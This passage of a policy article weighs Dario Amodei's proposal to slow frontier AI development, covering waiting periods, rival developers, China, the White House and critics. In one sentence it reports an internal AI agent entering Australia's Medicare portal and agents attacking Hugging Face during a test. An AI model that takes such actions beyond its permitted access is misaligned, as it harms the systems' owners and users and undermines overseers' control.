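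Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what a developer will do alone. The company will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of future ones, but Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter period a first small step, so competition may not explain the whole gap. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because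 researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

A joint agreement is therefore unnecessary for short repairs but probably necessary for a slowdown as long as the one Amodei describes.

### Developers who stay out

An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone might not slow frontier AI development much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If only two companies slowed down, they could lose their lead and their influence over other developers within one or two releases.

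Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expects research to continue. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

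Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, believes each company is responsible for releasing its products safely. This approach makes it clear whom to blame and needs no agreement between rivals. It works best when the harm comes from a product on sale and the company can afford to pay for the damage. But a rule about release would not have covered the internal agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal or the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers, who would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

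### China and the White House

Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers waited 60 to 90 days per generation and Chinese developers kept their present speed, that lead could disappear in two to six generations. Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of them learn from American models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

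Amodei proposes using export controls on chips and better protection against copying to hold China back while America slows. He also suggests negotiating with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Trying to hold China back makes those negotiations harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude it from governance. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-country race in which the lagging country stops trying to overtake when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. On that view, evidence about dangerous incidents would do more to bring about an agreement than export controls would. The American and Chinese governments now have a channel for sharing such evidence.

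President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has nevertheless held back particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the government is willing to slow a company when it sees a specific security threat, but not to set a general limit. A narrow rule for models that cross a defined threshold may have better prospects than a law to slow the whole industry, though Trump could still veto either.

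Two of Amodei's critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, go much further than he does, proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the familiar complaint that rules to slow the race protect established companies, in this case especially from open-source competitors.

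The charge fits some of his proposals better than others. Risk reports, audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer proportionately more, so they could well protect Anthropic. The waiting period, at least in Anthropic's own version, applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company catching up would not have to wait, so the rule would slow the leaders most. That makes the rule unattractive to whichever company is ahead, unless that company also fears what it is about to build.
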